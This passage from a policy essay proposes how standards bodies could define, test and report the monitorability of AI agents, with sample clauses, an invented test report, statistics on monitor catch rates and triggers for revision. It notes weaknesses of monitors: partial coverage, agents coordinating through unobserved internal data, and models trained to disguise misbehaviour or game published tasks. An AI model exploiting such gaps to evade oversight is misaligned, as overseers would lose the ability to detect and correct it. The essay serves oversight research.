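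Companies would report the opaque serial depth of these models, meaning how much they can compute unseen. To protect their designs, they could express it as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated by the same published method. If a company's deepest model went from 1.2 times the public model's depth to 6 times, outsiders would know of an important change without learning how the company made it. An outside evaluator could verify the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluator if it was false.

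Redwood Research points out that depth is an incomplete measure. Agents might pass each other internal data instead of written messages, which could let them coordinate unobserved with little increase in depth. Redwood Research wants companies to describe how their agents communicate, and outside experts to review the evidence on monitorability about every six months and run their own experiments. Under its proposal, each company would also publish a policy on risky designs, explaining how it would recognise them, what evidence would show that a design is acceptable, and how it would weigh better performance against weaker monitoring.

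Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay that Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute published in September 2026. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, Shah and Dragan want more scrutiny of training practices, and commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent designs. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model had not become harder to monitor.

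That last requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, and meeting it takes a lot of data. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour in the old model, and the new design is no worse. The developer would need about 800 misbehaving runs from each model to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, a fall of more than five percentage points. A large company could collect that many. It would be much harder to show that a steady catch rate in the test means a steady one in real use.

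### Five sample clauses

The clauses here are an illustration, and no committee has proposed them. They cover vocabulary, a test report, disclosure, a process duty and a threshold, with "shall" marking a requirement as in ISO documents. The vocabulary could begin like this:

> "Monitorability" means how well a stated monitor, given stated information, can detect a stated kind of misbehaviour.

Present evidence supports this clause, and it is needed because the UK AI Security Institute published two different definitions of monitorability on 2 December 2026. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines it as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines it as how far monitors can catch a particular system. If the hiring model honestly misread the dates on Marsh's application,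 noticing the mistake would count towards monitorability under the first definition but arguably not under the second. The sample clause avoids this problem by requiring people to say what the monitor is looking for.

A clause on test reports could read:

> Anyone who publishes a monitorability result shall state the monitor used, its prompt, the tasks, the information given to the monitor, the sample size and the uncertainty of each error rate.

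Cedar's report might then look like this.

| Item | Cedar's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | The version on sale, with its normal settings |
| Monitor | A named model and version, with its computing budget |
| Prompt | Full text attached |
| What the monitor saw | The reasoning text and the actions |
| Tasks | Ten software tasks, each with and without a secret harmful goal |
| Sample | 200 harmful runs and 400 honest ones |
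| Harmful runs caught | 160 of 200, or 80% (95% interval: 74–85%) |
| Honest runs flagged | 24 of 400, or 6% (95% interval: 4–9%) |

The computing budget belongs there because it can change the score, as *Monitoring Monitorability* found.

The intervals in the table are too narrow because they treat every run as independent. Cedar ran each task 20 times with a harmful goal, and a monitor that misses the harm in one run of a task will often miss it in the next. If the results within a task have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the interval for the catch rate widens to about 66–89%. Cedar should therefore state the number of tasks as well as the number of runs, and account for the repeated runs when calculating the uncertainty.

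Careful researchers already publish most of this. METR, for example, described its early set of six main tasks, which would take a person between two minutes and four hours, and printed the monitor's prompt in an appendix. The monitor gives each run a probability between 0 and 1, and METR set the cut-off so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. A committee would mostly be writing down good practice, so present evidence supports this clause too. The form should also allow for "no result". OpenAI notes that g-mean² is undefined when a planted influence doesn't make the behaviour more common, so any number a company had to enter in that case would be meaningless.

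For disclosure, the committee could adapt Davies and Bearman's list:

> With each major release, the developer shall provide the five kinds of information and state what share of its agents' activity the monitor covers in practice.

The last part, on coverage, is an addition, because Davies and Bearman left it out of their scope. Coverage matters at least as much as the catch rate. A monitor that catches 85% of the misbehaviour in what it reads, but reads only half of the activity, will catch about 43% of the total. OpenAI's monitor wasn't running at all during the Hugging Face incident.

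The evidence supports most of this clause, since at least one developer has already reported each of its five items. The developer should list each faithfulness test result separately, because a combined score would imply that someone knows how to weigh one kind of unfaithfulness against another. Only qualified evaluators should have access to the raw reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing it, because public attention might push developers to tidy it up.

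A process duty could deal with training:

> The developer shall record any training pressure on the reasoning text, including rewards and choices between model versions that depended on that text, and shall show the record to its outside evaluators.

Davies and Bearman gave this kind of information 5 points for informativeness but only 1 for outside verification, and left it off their list. The low verification score is a good reason not to rely on a public statement, but a weaker reason not to keep a record, because an evaluator working inside the company could compare the record with the training code.

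The record has to be specific, because "We used reinforcement learning" would be true of nearly every leading model. A useful entry might record that Cedar rewarded short outputs for 300 training steps, that the reasoning text counted toward the length, and that an engineer noticed this seven weeks later. The record should also cover indirect influences, such as the training on model-generated data that Pachocki and his co-authors studied. Present evidence supports a duty to record all this, but not a ban on training on the reasoning text, because some kinds of that training may help.

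A threshold might say:

> The developer shall not release a model if the monitor catches less than 80% of misbehaviour in the shared test.

No evidence supports this clause yet. Nobody knows how much harm a model scoring 79% would do compared with one scoring 81%, or whether either score would hold outside the test.

A milder clause could require a written explanation whenever the catch rate falls by more than ten points between releases. With 200 independent harmful runs from each model and an unchanged true catch rate of 80%, chance alone would produce such a fall less than 1% of the time. After such a false alarm, the developer would spend an afternoon writing the explanation but could still sell its model.

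### NIST, ISO/IEC or a European standard?

The same clauses would have quite different effects depending on who published them.

| | Speed | Force | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance | Months to a year or so | Voluntary, though laws and contracts can refer to it | Easy, because NIST can issue a new version without a vote |
| ISO/IEC technical specification | Up to three years to reach the approval stage | Can contain requirements, but companies choose whether to follow it | Slower, because the committee has to agree on a revision and vote again |
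| Harmonised European standard | Probably slowest, since the Commission would first have to request it | Gives a presumption of conformity with the law | Hardest, because a new edition needs another assessment and citation |

NIST is the best place to start. It held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 and announced the resulting report on 2 November, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Guidance would take longer to produce than a workshop report, but NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work, so the vocabulary and the test report would fit its existing plans. A developer could still ignore the guidance, although California's SB 53 would make that a little less likely.

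A technical specification makes sense once several companies have used the test report for a year or two and learned which entries people misunderstand. It would reach developers in countries that pay little attention to NIST. SC 42 could reuse the approach of TS 12791, in which an organisation chooses a metric and documents why, but it should add the shared test so that readers can compare results.

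A harmonised standard would be a mistake for now. Companies that meet one gain a presumption of conformity with the law, which is most valuable to them when the measure is lenient. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that companies file reports on monitorability with the AI Office under the EU's code of practice. The AI Office could ask for those reports in a common format, which would be quicker than waiting for CEN and CENELEC to write a standard.

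### When to change it

A committee should write down in advance what would make it act, because a promise to review the standard "as the science develops" would let it put off the review indefinitely. The figures in this table are also illustrative, but an outsider could check every one of them.

| What the committee would do | What would trigger it |
|---|---|
| Revise the readability scale | On 200 texts, the automated grade differs from a human panel's by more than half a point on average |
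| Replace the shared test | Every leading model scores above 95%, or two approved monitors disagree about which of two models is easier to monitor in more than a quarter of pairs |
| Withdraw the shared test | Researchers train a model to disguise its misbehaviour, and its score falls by less than five points although the monitor now misses most of the misbehaviour in a separate check |
| Withdraw the reporting duty for reasoning text | For two years running, reading the text raises the catch rate by less than five points at every leading developer |
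| Consider a threshold | The test passes checks of repeatability, prediction and resistance to gaming |

For repeatability, a standard could require three laboratories to test the same model separately and get catch rates within five percentage points of one another. If the true rate is 80% and each laboratory uses 200 independent harmful runs, they would miss this target about 40% of the time even if they did everything identically. With 800 runs each, they would miss it only about 3% of the time.

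It is harder to check whether the test predicts what happens in use, because a developer mostly learns about misbehaviour from the monitor and usually doesn't see the cases it missed. Auditors could search a random sample of logs without using the monitor's results. They could count both incidents and near-misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that did not become incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Suppose they find 40 cases and the monitor had flagged 31 of them. That is 78%, close to the 80% in Cedar's test report, but with so few cases the true rate could be between the low 60s and the high 80s. The committee would need several hundred cases, probably pooled from many companies, before it could say that the test is predictive.

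To check whether developers can game the test, the committee could wait until a year after the test is published, then give the developers' newest models tasks that the models have never seen. If the models do much better on the published tasks than on the new ones, the test isn't ready for a threshold.

Even if a test passed all three checks, someone would still have to decide how many harmful actions may go unnoticed. That limit depends on what the agents are allowed to do. An agent that drafts emails and one that runs a power grid should not have the same limit, so the regulator or buyer responsible for each use is better placed than the committee to set it.
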